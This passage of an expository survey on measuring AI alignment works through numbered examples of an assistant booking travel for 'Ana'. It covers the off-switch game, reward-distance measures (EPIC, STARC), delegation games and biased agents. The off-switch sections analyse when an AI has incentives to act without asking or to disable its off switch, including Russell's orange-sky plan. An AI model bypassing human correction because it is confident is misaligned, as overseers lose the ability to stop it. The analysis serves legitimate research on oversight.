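| Probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, original utilities | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6 | 2 |
| Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, rescaled utilities | 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8 | 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 6 | 2 |

Only the product of probability and utility affects the choice, and the rescaling leaves every product unchanged. We can rule out the second explanation by assuming that the train is worth the same to Ana in any weather, but her bookings don't establish this.

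The choice of explanation matters when an agent replaces her beliefs with its own. Suppose an assistant assigns a storm a probability of 0.5. Under the known-utility definition, it should combine its own probabilities with her utilities. If it accepts the first explanation, it uses her original utilities and books the train (expected utility 6 to 5). If it accepts the second, it books the flight (8 to 6). Under policy alignment, it books the flight either way, because it uses her probabilities together with her utilities. This is one of Demski's main arguments for policy alignment.

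A wider result of the same kind comes from a decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains. In this theory a person ranks propositions, such as "it will be fine", roughly by how welcome the news would be. Each proposition A has a probability p(A) and a utility U(A). If we set the zero of utility so that the average over all possibilities is 0, the following transformation leaves every ranking unchanged:

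p′(A) = p(A) · (1 + c · U(A))

U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + c · U(A))

Here c can be any number that keeps all the new probabilities positive. (We can also multiply the new utilities by a positive constant, as usual.) With c = 0.1, Ana's expectations for a week away might change like this:

| Weather | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 |
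| Mixed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stormy | 0.4 | −5 | 0.2 | −10 |

The first Ana expects storms and moderately dislikes them, while the second thinks they are unlikely and dreads them. Both rank every piece of news in the same order. For example, "fine or mixed" is worth 3.33 to the first and 2.5 to the second, but both rank it below "fine" and above "mixed". The flight example uses a simpler, related transformation, in which the rescaling depends on the state of the world rather than on the utility of the proposition.

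Other theories determine unique probabilities because they require more preferences. Broome explains that they require a person to rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, even if the event could not cause the outcome, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey and Bolker use only propositions with the probabilities the person actually gives them. Their theory also determines unique probabilities if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

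People disagree about how much this matters. In *probability is real and value is complex*, Demski works through a choice between two paths. After the transformation, taking the left path looks like evidence about which world the traveller is in, but the best choice stays the same. One commenter called the result a cool mathematical trick and asked why we should think it anything more. Shah suggested that beliefs, unlike ideal utilities, change with new information. That difference is real, but we can't use it to work out which explanation of Ana's booking is right. If both versions of her see the same forecast and agree on how likely it was in each kind of weather, their odds change by the same factor and they keep making the same bookings.

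An agent must sometimes separate a person's beliefs from her values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) considers a human evaluator who gives positive feedback to a robot hand that is in front of a ball but has not grasped it. Taken at face value, the feedback rewards holding the hand there. If we know that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer that she values grasping and reward that instead.

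### The off-switch game

The estimated-utility definition seems to offer its own safeguard, because an agent that is unsure what the principal wants has a reason to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this idea. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

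Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A human who never errs allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The robot gains 1.2 by deferring, which is the expected loss that she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

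If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the value of U, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 4 − 0.4 × ε × 3 = 2.4 − 3.6ε

This exceeds 1.2 as long as she errs less than a third of the time. But a robot that is certain U is +4 loses by waiting if there is any chance that she will wrongly switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in several models of imperfect human rationality, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

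For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The slope measures how closely her decisions track her interests. If she pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and waiting could only lose value, as it would if lightning were to switch the robot off. Their example of a case where deference is wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool: the car is sure what it should do, and the passenger is a poor judge.

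In the paper's simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain always waits and is too inefficient to be useful.

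### When the agent has a reason not to defer

The human in this game knows exactly what the action is worth to her, but Ana was unsure what the flight was worth because there might be a storm. She gave a storm a probability of 0.5, while the assistant gave it 0.2. If the assistant proposes the flight, she expects it to be worth 5, so she refuses and takes the train, which is worth 6. By the assistant's beliefs, booking the flight without asking is worth 8. An assistant that maximises her utility by its own beliefs will therefore not ask, even though it has her exact utility function and she chooses correctly given her beliefs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this problem in general by letting the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the AI new incentives to disable its off switch.

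*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that deference can also fail when communication is slightly unreliable. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to an always reliable answer has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Alice may lie or deceive herself, or Rob may mishear her. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the expected value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The earlier example tolerated one error in three, but the threshold is lower here because Rob is much more confident that the action is good.

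This is consistent with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off in expectation, because deferring also requires Rob to give up the option of ignoring Alice's answer. When ε is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer before deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob then books regardless of what she says.

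Neth adds that Good's theorem may not apply to real AI systems. Agents that give special weight to worst cases, or that have imprecise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

Neth accepts the objection that Rob is right not to defer to a noisy signal when he has good reason to be confident, provided his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would let people correct it. If deference depends on the robot's prior over those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. The danger grows with the stakes. In an example Neth borrows from Stuart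 Russell, an AI considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that we would approve, it may go ahead without asking.

Policy alignment deals with Ana's refusal but not Rob's. An assistant that uses Ana's probabilities would not choose to book the flight in the first place. But even if Rob estimates what Alice wants using her own beliefs, a 2% chance of a misleading answer would still make booking at once the better choice. Demski points out that a policy-aligned AI could approve of its own plan and still conclude that humans would want it to accept correction on principle, but adds that this conclusion isn't guaranteed.

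## Measuring how far an agent is from its principal's preferences

Objective matching only distinguishes agents that share their principal's utility function from agents that don't. Almost no real agent will share it exactly, so it would be more useful to know how much an agent's utility function differs from the principal's and how much worse off the principal is as a result.

Suppose Ana can get to a meeting by direct flight, train or overnight coach. Assistant B has her values for the flight and the train swapped, and assistant C has her values for the train and the coach swapped.

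| | Flight | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Value loss compares the assistants by how much value she loses through their bookings. When all three options are available, B books the train and she loses 4, while C books the flight and she loses nothing. When there are no flights, B rightly books the train, but C books the coach and she loses 6.

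We can also compare the utility functions directly after putting them on a common scale. We subtract the mean, 5.33, from each function's utilities, then divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 7.12 for all three functions. Ana's utilities become (0.66, 0.09, −0.75) and B's become (0.09, 0.66, −0.75). The straight-line distance between these points is 0.79. Halving it gives 0.40, on a scale from 0 for identical preferences to 1 for exactly opposite ones. C's halved distance from Ana is 0.60.

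| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Halved distance from Ana's utilities | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Loss with all three options | 4 | 0 |
| Loss without the flight | 0 | 6 |
| Loss without the train | 0 | 0 |
| Loss without the coach | 4 | 0 |
| Average loss over these four cases | 2 | 1.5 |

Loss depends on which options are available, but the distance between two utility functions over the same three outcomes doesn't. B's preferences are closer to Ana's, yet if the four cases are equally common, C will serve her slightly better. If a flight is always available, C will serve her as well as an assistant with her exact utilities.

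Distance is a better guide to the worst case. Suppose the assistants might have to choose between any two gambles over the three outcomes. B is indifferent between the flight and a gamble with a 60% chance of the train and a 40% chance of the coach. Ana values the flight at 10 and the gamble at 3.6, so she loses 6.4 if B picks the gamble. C is indifferent between the coach and a gamble with a 60% chance of the flight and a 40% chance of the train, so she loses 8.4 if C picks the coach. No other pair of gambles could lead to a larger loss for Ana with either assistant.

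### Distances between reward functions

When an agent takes many steps, we have to ignore more differences between reward functions, because potential shaping and redistribution over successor states also leave the ordering of policies unchanged. The assistant that moved Ana between home and a client shows why. Treat each reward function as a list of four numbers, one for each possible move. The shaped reward is 4.9 away from Ana's own, even though it ranks every policy as she does, while the reward with an arrival bonus of 2 is only 2 away and ranks some policies differently.

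In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which became the most widely used distance. It removes potential shaping from both reward functions and then measures how strongly the results correlate, so rescaling doesn't affect the distance either. EPIC ignores how the environment behaves, so it can't discount differences that come from redistribution. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two whose EPIC distance is almost 1, even though they order all policies identically.

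Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also object, in *STARC*, that EPIC's upper limit on the principal's loss grows with the size of the numbers in her reward function. Adding 1,000 to every reward raises the limit enormously without changing how much she can lose. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), works in three steps.

**Canonicalise.** Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards under that policy. Then replace each reward with

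c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the states S′ to which action a might lead. Adding γV(S′) − V(s) is a form of potential shaping, and taking the average is a form of redistribution. If someone has already shaped the reward with a potential Φ, then V is lower by exactly Φ and the two cancel. All reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution therefore end up the same. (In the choice between flight, train and coach, V is the mean utility of the three options, so this step is just the subtraction of the mean.)

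Normalising the result means dividing it by its length, so that rescaling makes no difference. Other measures of size also work, including the gap between the best and worst policies' expected totals.

**Measure.** Take the distance between the two results. The straight-line distance will do, as will the angle between them.

Here are the steps applied to Ana's visits to her client, with a random policy for V and the distance halved.

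| | Ana's reward | After potential shaping | Arrival bonus of 2 | Arrival bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before canonicalising | 0 | 4.9 | 2 | 10 |
| Home → home | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.625 | −3.625 |
| Home → client | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.625 | 3.625 |
| Client → client | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Client → home | −1.375 | −1.375 | −1.125 | −0.125 |
| Halved STARC distance | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

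Each canonicalised number measures how much better or worse a move is than acting at random from the same place. For Ana, by far the most important move is staying with the client once she is there, but with a bonus of 10 it is setting out.

### Why the distance limits the loss

Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the principal's reward R₁ under policy π, and J₂(π) the same for the agent's reward R₂. Suppose the agent switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good by its own reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the principal's loss from the switch satisfies

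J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where d is any STARC distance and U is a positive constant. They also prove a lower limit: for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂), with L another positive constant. Both constants depend on the environment but not on the reward functions. Value loss is the special case in which π₁ is the principal's best policy and π₂ the agent's.

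The proof can be pictured geometrically. Each policy is described by how often it makes each move, with later moves counting for less. Its expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that move. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a vector, with better policies lying further along its direction. Canonicalising removes any part of the vector that can't affect a comparison between policies, and normalising removes differences in length, so two reward functions then differ only by the angle between their vectors.

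The upper limit holds because, if the angle is small, an agent that moves forward in its own direction can't go far backward in the principal's. The lower limit holds because the solid has some thickness in every direction that matters, so for any nonzero angle there are two policies that the principal and agent rank oppositely. In the choice between flight, train and coach, the solid is a triangle, and the directions of B and C are 47° and 73° from Ana's. Their worst-case losses, as fractions of her range of 10, are 1.6 and 1.4 times their halved distances.

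Skalse and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve much on STARC, because any distance with both limits must agree with theirs up to constant factors. But those factors matter for working out how much a principal would lose at a distance of 0.1. Both the factors and the distance itself depend on the environment. If flights stop and we recalculate for the train and the coach alone, B's distance from Ana falls to 0 and C's rises to 1.

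A distance is also easier to interpret if we know how far apart two unrelated reward functions would be. Skalse and Abate state that almost all such pairs have a halved distance near 0.5, but their formula gives about 0.71. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, because the products of their coordinates are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, and half of that is 0.71. The figure of 0.5 would be right for angles, since 90° is half of 180°. With 1,000 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs have halved distances between 0.68 and 0.73. With only three outcomes, the distances don't cluster this way and can easily fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

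Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.86 for a STARC distance that used the same kind of length. Measuring length by summing absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.87. The choice of length measure mattered far more for EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.05 under one combination.

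STARC was also tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, where the distance could only be estimated by sampling. The halved estimates were 0.45 for a shaped version of the true reward, 0.63 for a reward with an extra target, 0.69 for a random reward and 0.85 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, but the shaped reward should have scored 0 and the reversed one 1. The overestimates probably occur because the calculation adds absolute values, so sampling noise accumulates. Such an estimate can rank candidate rewards, but it would be hard to use in the formula for the upper limit.

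### How small errors become large losses

Developers can check a learned reward function by measuring its average error on test data. Skalse and colleagues object that a low error shows only that the function is accurate on similar data, and that optimising the function leads the agent into situations unlike those in the test data.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible itineraries, of which 500 are worth 10 to Ana and 500 are worth 0. Her assistant has learned the right value for 999 of them, but thinks one of the worthless ones is worth 20. Its average error is 0.02, but it books that itinerary every time, so Ana gets 0 instead of 10, the largest possible loss.

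The distance between the two utility functions also gives little warning, since half of it is only 0.06. The upper limit still holds, but U has to be at least 16 here. An agent that searches for the highest value will find a single large overestimate however many of the other values are accurate, while the distance spreads that error over all 1,000 values.

One can instead train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result could come from either the training or the learned reward.

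A reward function can also omit something the principal values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about an agent that optimises such a reward indefinitely with limited resources. For example, an assistant might divide €100 between the speed and comfort of Ana's trip. Her utility is ln(speed) + ln(comfort), with both measured in euros, but the assistant's reward counts only speed.

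If it starts with €20 on speed, its first changes help her, because she wants to travel faster. Her utility rises from 7.38 to 7.82 as the spending approaches an even split. It then falls without limit, reaching 4.60 when only €1 is left for comfort and −2.30 when a tenth of a cent is left.

If her utility were √speed + √comfort instead, the same assistant could never cost her more than 4.14, because a trip with no comfort at all would be merely bad. So the omission alone doesn't make the loss unlimited. The principal's utility must also have no floor, and the agent must be able to keep taking resources from what the reward leaves out. The STARC limit offers no protection in such cases, because it is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, and here that gap is infinite. (Skalse and colleagues prove it only for finitely many states and actions.)

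### Comparing policies

Sometimes we know what an agent does but not its utility function. We can then compare its policy π with the policy π* that the principal would choose. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₐ π*(a) · ln(π*(a) / π(a))

which is 0 when the policies are identical. Its unit is the nat.

Suppose an agent does what the principal would do 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time does something that causes her a loss of 1,000. The divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, and the expected loss is 10. If each departure caused a loss of 1 instead, the expected loss would be 0.01, but the divergence would be the same. If Ana always takes the earlier of two equally good trains and her assistant chooses between them by tossing a coin, the divergence is 0.69 nats, but she loses nothing.

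With all three options available, B never books the flight Ana would choose, so its divergence is infinite even though its loss is 4. If we swap the two policies in the formula, the agent that departs from the principal's choice 1% of the time also has an infinite divergence, because the principal would never make the agent's other choices.

If we know the largest loss a single choice can cause, a standard inequality shows that the expected loss is at most that amount multiplied by √(D/2), where D is the divergence. For the agent that departs 1% of the time, this bound is 71, while the actual expected loss is 10. Small divergences also add up over repeated decisions. Over 100 independent decisions, the total is about 1 nat and the chance of at least one departure is 63%, which matters if one departure is enough to cause lasting harm.

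A low divergence is poor evidence of shared preferences. An agent that chooses each option a with probability proportional to e^u(a) is more likely to pick better options but sometimes errs. If its utilities are Ana's divided by 100, it books the flight, train and coach with probabilities of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32. For an agent with the opposite utilities, the probabilities are about 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. The divergence between the two agents' choice probabilities is only 0.003 nats, but the halved distance between their utility functions is 1, the maximum.

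Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if we exclude agents that barely care what happens, like these two, by requiring every reward function to have the same overall size. For any rule that turns rewards into policies continuously, some reward functions of equal size are almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly identical policies. This can happen because most of a reward function's size may come from parts that don't affect behaviour.

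### Several principals, each with an agent

Ana's assistant will often have to deal with other people's assistants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which each of n principals hands all decisions to her own agent. It gives separate measures of alignment and capability, for each agent and for the agents as a group.

*Individual alignment* is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's and principal's utility functions. Calculated as above, it is 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C. *Individual capability* is the share of its attainable utility that an agent gets, given what the others do, from 0 for the worst available result to 1 for the best. If B booked the flight by mistake, it would get 6 on its own scale from 0 to 10, so its capability would be 0.6. Ana would have her favourite option, so improving B's capability without changing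 its utilities would make her worse off.

*Collective alignment* measures how close the agents' preferences are to their combined welfare, giving more weight to agents with larger utilities. *Collective capability* measures how much welfare the agents recover by cooperating, as a share of what self-interested play would lose. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed.

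In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. Each passenger has the same utilities as their car. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different roads, the passengers would get 4 on average. The passengers therefore do worse on average than they could, even though each car is individually perfectly aligned and perfectly capable.

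Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger, approaching the whole range of possible welfare, even when the agents' preferences are almost identical. The traveller's dilemma shows how. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner's assistant to claim a whole number of euros from 2 to 100. If the claims match, it pays both in full. If they differ, it pays the lower claimant the lower claim plus €2, and the other the lower claim minus €2. The two payments never differ by more than €4, so the assistants want nearly the same thing. But if both plan to claim €100, either can get €101 by claiming €99, which gives the other a reason to claim €98, and so on until both claim €2, the only stable result.

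The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' average loss, the gap between the best average utility they could have and what they actually get. In the published version of the paper, Sourbut and colleagues state it as

loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The terms work as follows:

- (4K/n) · Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) is the contribution of misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, and m̂ᵢ is the length of its principal's utility function after subtracting the mean, so misalignment matters more when the principal has more at stake. K converts a distance into the largest difference it allows on a single outcome.
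- w₀ − w_ε is the contribution of individual incompetence. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The agents' average utility is w₀ in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε in the worst case when each agent may fall short of its best response by as much as its capability allows.
- (1 − CC)(w* − w₀) is the contribution of failed cooperation. Here w* is the best average utility the agents could reach together, and CC is their collective capability.
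- r* converts the agents' units into the principals'.
- R corrects for the fact that this conversion rate may differ from one pair to the next. It disappears if the rates are equal, or if all the agents have the same preferences.

The correction R is needed because individual alignment ignores scale. Suppose Ana and another traveller, Omar, both want the last seat on a flight, which is worth 10 to her and 4 to him. Ana's assistant uses her numbers, while Omar's uses his multiplied by 10. Both assistants are perfectly aligned. If they cooperate perfectly to maximise their combined utility, they give the seat to Omar, because 40 is more than 10. The principals' average utility is then 2, when it could have been 5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative agents always reach an outcome where no principal could do better without making another worse off, but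 the principals' total utility is not necessarily the highest possible.

The bound can be loose. With one principal and one agent who always picks its favourite option, only the misalignment term remains. For three outcomes the smallest K that works is 0.82, so the theorem bounds Ana's loss at 9.2 with B and 13.9 with C, although she can lose at most 10. The loss from incompetence is also hard to bound, because however small a shortfall we allow each agent, there is some game in which perfectly capable agents would reach the ideal result but slightly fallible ones can end up close to the worst.

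Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step, each with about ten outcomes. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser.

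They then tried to estimate the measures from limited samples, using 100 random games of various sizes, the largest with 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what else an agent could have achieved. But each sample listed what the outcome was worth to every agent and every principal, which an evaluator of a real AI system wouldn't know.

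## When an imperfectly aligned agent is worth delegating to

Value loss compares an agent with the best available policy. But Ana may know too little about the weather to follow that policy herself, so when she decides whether to use an assistant, she should compare the assistant's policy with the one she would follow alone. An assistant whose goals differ slightly from hers may still get her a better outcome than she would get alone, if it has better information.

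### An informed agent with a bias

Economists have a simple model of this trade-off. Suppose Ana has to change trains, and the ideal time to allow for the change is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 hour. Her assistant knows the ideal time but always allows b hours more, perhaps because missed connections make extra work for it. Her loss is the square of the difference between the time allowed and the ideal time.

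If the assistant decides, she loses b² every time. If she decides alone, her best choice is half an hour, and her expected loss is 1/12. Delegating is therefore better as long as b is below √(1/12), or about 0.29 hours (17 minutes).

She could instead ask the assistant for the ideal time and then decide herself. But the assistant has a reason to exaggerate, so she can't take its answer at face value. If b is 0.1, it can credibly tell her only whether the ideal time is below or above 0.3 hours, and she then allows 0.15 or 0.65 hours. When the ideal time is exactly 0.3, the assistant wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Her expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she ignores the assistant and 0.01 if she delegates.

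*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by communicating with it, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. The veto was useful in the off-switch game because the human knew what the action was worth and the robot didn't, whereas here the principal knows less than the agent.

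A veto may also give her less control than it seems to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A poorly informed principal approves what her agent proposes because she might pick something worse herself. If Ana has time to look into only one booking in ten, her assistant effectively decides the other nine, though she has the final say on all of them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who gives up the formal right as well loses control, but her agent has more reason to find out which option is best because she can no longer overrule it. Ana would get that benefit from an AI assistant only if it searches harder when it expects to get its way.

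In these models the principal knows how biased her agent is. Herrmann and colleagues consider that unrealistic for AI, so they let her be uncertain about how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and what its *reach* is, meaning which actions it can take and so which decisions it will face.

### Delegating every decision

Suppose first that the assistant has Ana's utilities and differs only in its beliefs. She would delegate every possible decision to it if, whatever the options, she expected its choice to be at least as good for her as her own. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, prove that this is equivalent to a condition on beliefs that they call *total trust*:

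E_p[X | E_q[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. E_p is the principal's expectation and E_q the agent's. If she learns only that the agent's estimate of X is at least t, her own estimate must then be at least t as well. She doesn't have to adopt the agent's estimate exactly.

Suppose Ana gives a storm a probability of 0.5. She believes that the assistant assigns clear weather a probability of 0.8 on clear days and a storm a probability of 0.9 on stormy days. It is never certain, but it always considers the actual weather more likely, and she totally trusts it. It books the flight on clear days and the train on stormy ones, for an average of 8. On her own, she would always take the train and get 6.

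A weaker condition would not be enough. Suppose she would expect a flight to be worth only 7 on the days when the assistant estimates it at 8 or more. If the assistant has to choose between that flight and a train worth just under 8, it picks the flight on exactly those days, when she would do better on the train. She should therefore book the train every time rather than delegate the choice.

The condition has to cover amounts as well as probabilities. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible states, to which the principal assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. If she learned that the agent was confident of some event, she would be confident of it too, and the same holds for conditional probabilities. Yet one gamble pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The agent's probabilities depend on the state, but it expects to gain in all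 three, so it always accepts the gamble, even though the principal expects to lose 0.26 on it.

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's utilities differ from the principal's too. They prove that she would delegate every decision if and only if, for each combination of beliefs and utilities she thinks the agent might have, the agent would prefer option a to option b whenever learning that combination would make her prefer a to b.

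A single disagreement is enough for the condition to fail. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1% chance that her assistant earns a commission of 5 on flights, and that the probability of a storm is 0.5 whether or not it does. The assistant can choose a flight or a train, but if it doesn't earn commission on flights, she stays at home whichever it picks. The choice therefore matters only if the assistant does earn the commission, and then it picks the flight, which is worth 1 less to her than the train, so she should make this choice herself.

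This is an unusual travel booking, but the proof needs such options. It assumes that whenever a and b are possible, so is "a if some event happens, otherwise b". It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that the principal can't rely on it to break ties in her favour.

The theorem's condition does not depend on the size of the disagreement. A commission of 0.01 would violate it just as a commission of 5 does, although Ana could never lose more than 0.01 on a booking with the smaller commission. If she can tolerate small losses, a distance between utility functions that bounds her loss will be more useful to her.

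### Delegating a known range of decisions

Most delegation is narrower than this. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, and her agent will put it at either 0.6 or 0.4. She considers the agent so underconfident that 0.6 would convince her it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. Someone will offer a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects the agent to buy exactly when it is going to rain. At any other price, the agent does what she would have done on her own. So she can safely delegate this decision, even though at a price of 0.9 the agent would refuse the ticket and she would buy it if she learned that the agent's probability was 0.6.

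The same is true of an agent with different values. The commissioned assistant books flights whenever the probability of a storm is below 0.9. Suppose it sees the forecast for each trip, while Ana knows only how often each forecast occurs.

| Forecasts, equally common | Ana decides alone | Commissioned assistant | Faithful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.95 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
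| 0.5 and 0.8 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |

With the first mix of forecasts she should use the commissioned assistant, and with the last she should avoid it. Its values are equally far from hers in both. (She might also pay it in a way that changes its bookings and leaves its values alone.)

To score an agent over a range of problems, Herrmann and colleagues restrict themselves to gambles that it can accept or refuse, where refusing is worth 0. With finitely many gambles, the expected loss is

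L = Σₛ p(s) · Σ_g μ(g) · |g(s)| · m(g, s)

Here μ(g) is the probability of facing gamble g, and g(s) is what accepting it is worth to the principal in state s. The term m(g, s) is 1 if the agent accepts a gamble that loses in s or refuses one that wins, and 0 otherwise. The total loss is how far the principal falls short of what she would get if someone who knew s made every decision. If she and the agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's loss is no greater than her own.

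In the paper's main example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. On her own, she always opens it, for an expected value of 2. Bob, who could choose for her, first learns one of the two values that are not in the box. But he also has a private stake in opening it, equally likely to be worth +4 or −3 to him. Herrmann and colleagues describe Bob's utility as Alice's plus a constant, which taken literally would make the two equivalent. Their calculations add the constant only when he opens the box, so his preferences can differ from hers.

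| In the box | Bob rules out | What Alice gets if Bob's stake is +4 | What Alice gets if it is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **2** | **1.83** |

With a stake of +4, Bob opens the box whatever he learns. With a stake of −3, he opens it only when he knows that it doesn't contain −5. Alice therefore expects 23/12, or about 1.92, if she delegates. Her expected loss is 21/12 if Bob decides and 20/12 if she does, so she should keep the decision, though only just.

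If Bob had no stake, his information would raise her expectation to 2.33. A stake between −1.5 and +1 would do no harm either, because it would not change any of his decisions. If his two possible stakes had been +4 and −1, she would have expected 2.17 and should have delegated. So an agent's information may help her more than its misalignment harms her, even when the misalignment changes some of its decisions.

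### An agent that faces different decisions

In the next example, Herrmann and colleagues give Bob the same beliefs and utilities as Alice. Alice can come across three boxes, while Bob can come across those three and two more. Each is equally likely to come across any of the boxes available to them, and opens the box if its average is at least 0.

| Possible contents | Average | Value under their rule | Who can reach it |
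|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | 2 | both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | 0 | both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | 0 (they leave it shut) | both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | Bob |

Alice expects 0.67 on her own and 1.9 if she delegates, so she would gain by delegating to Bob for any fee below 1.23.

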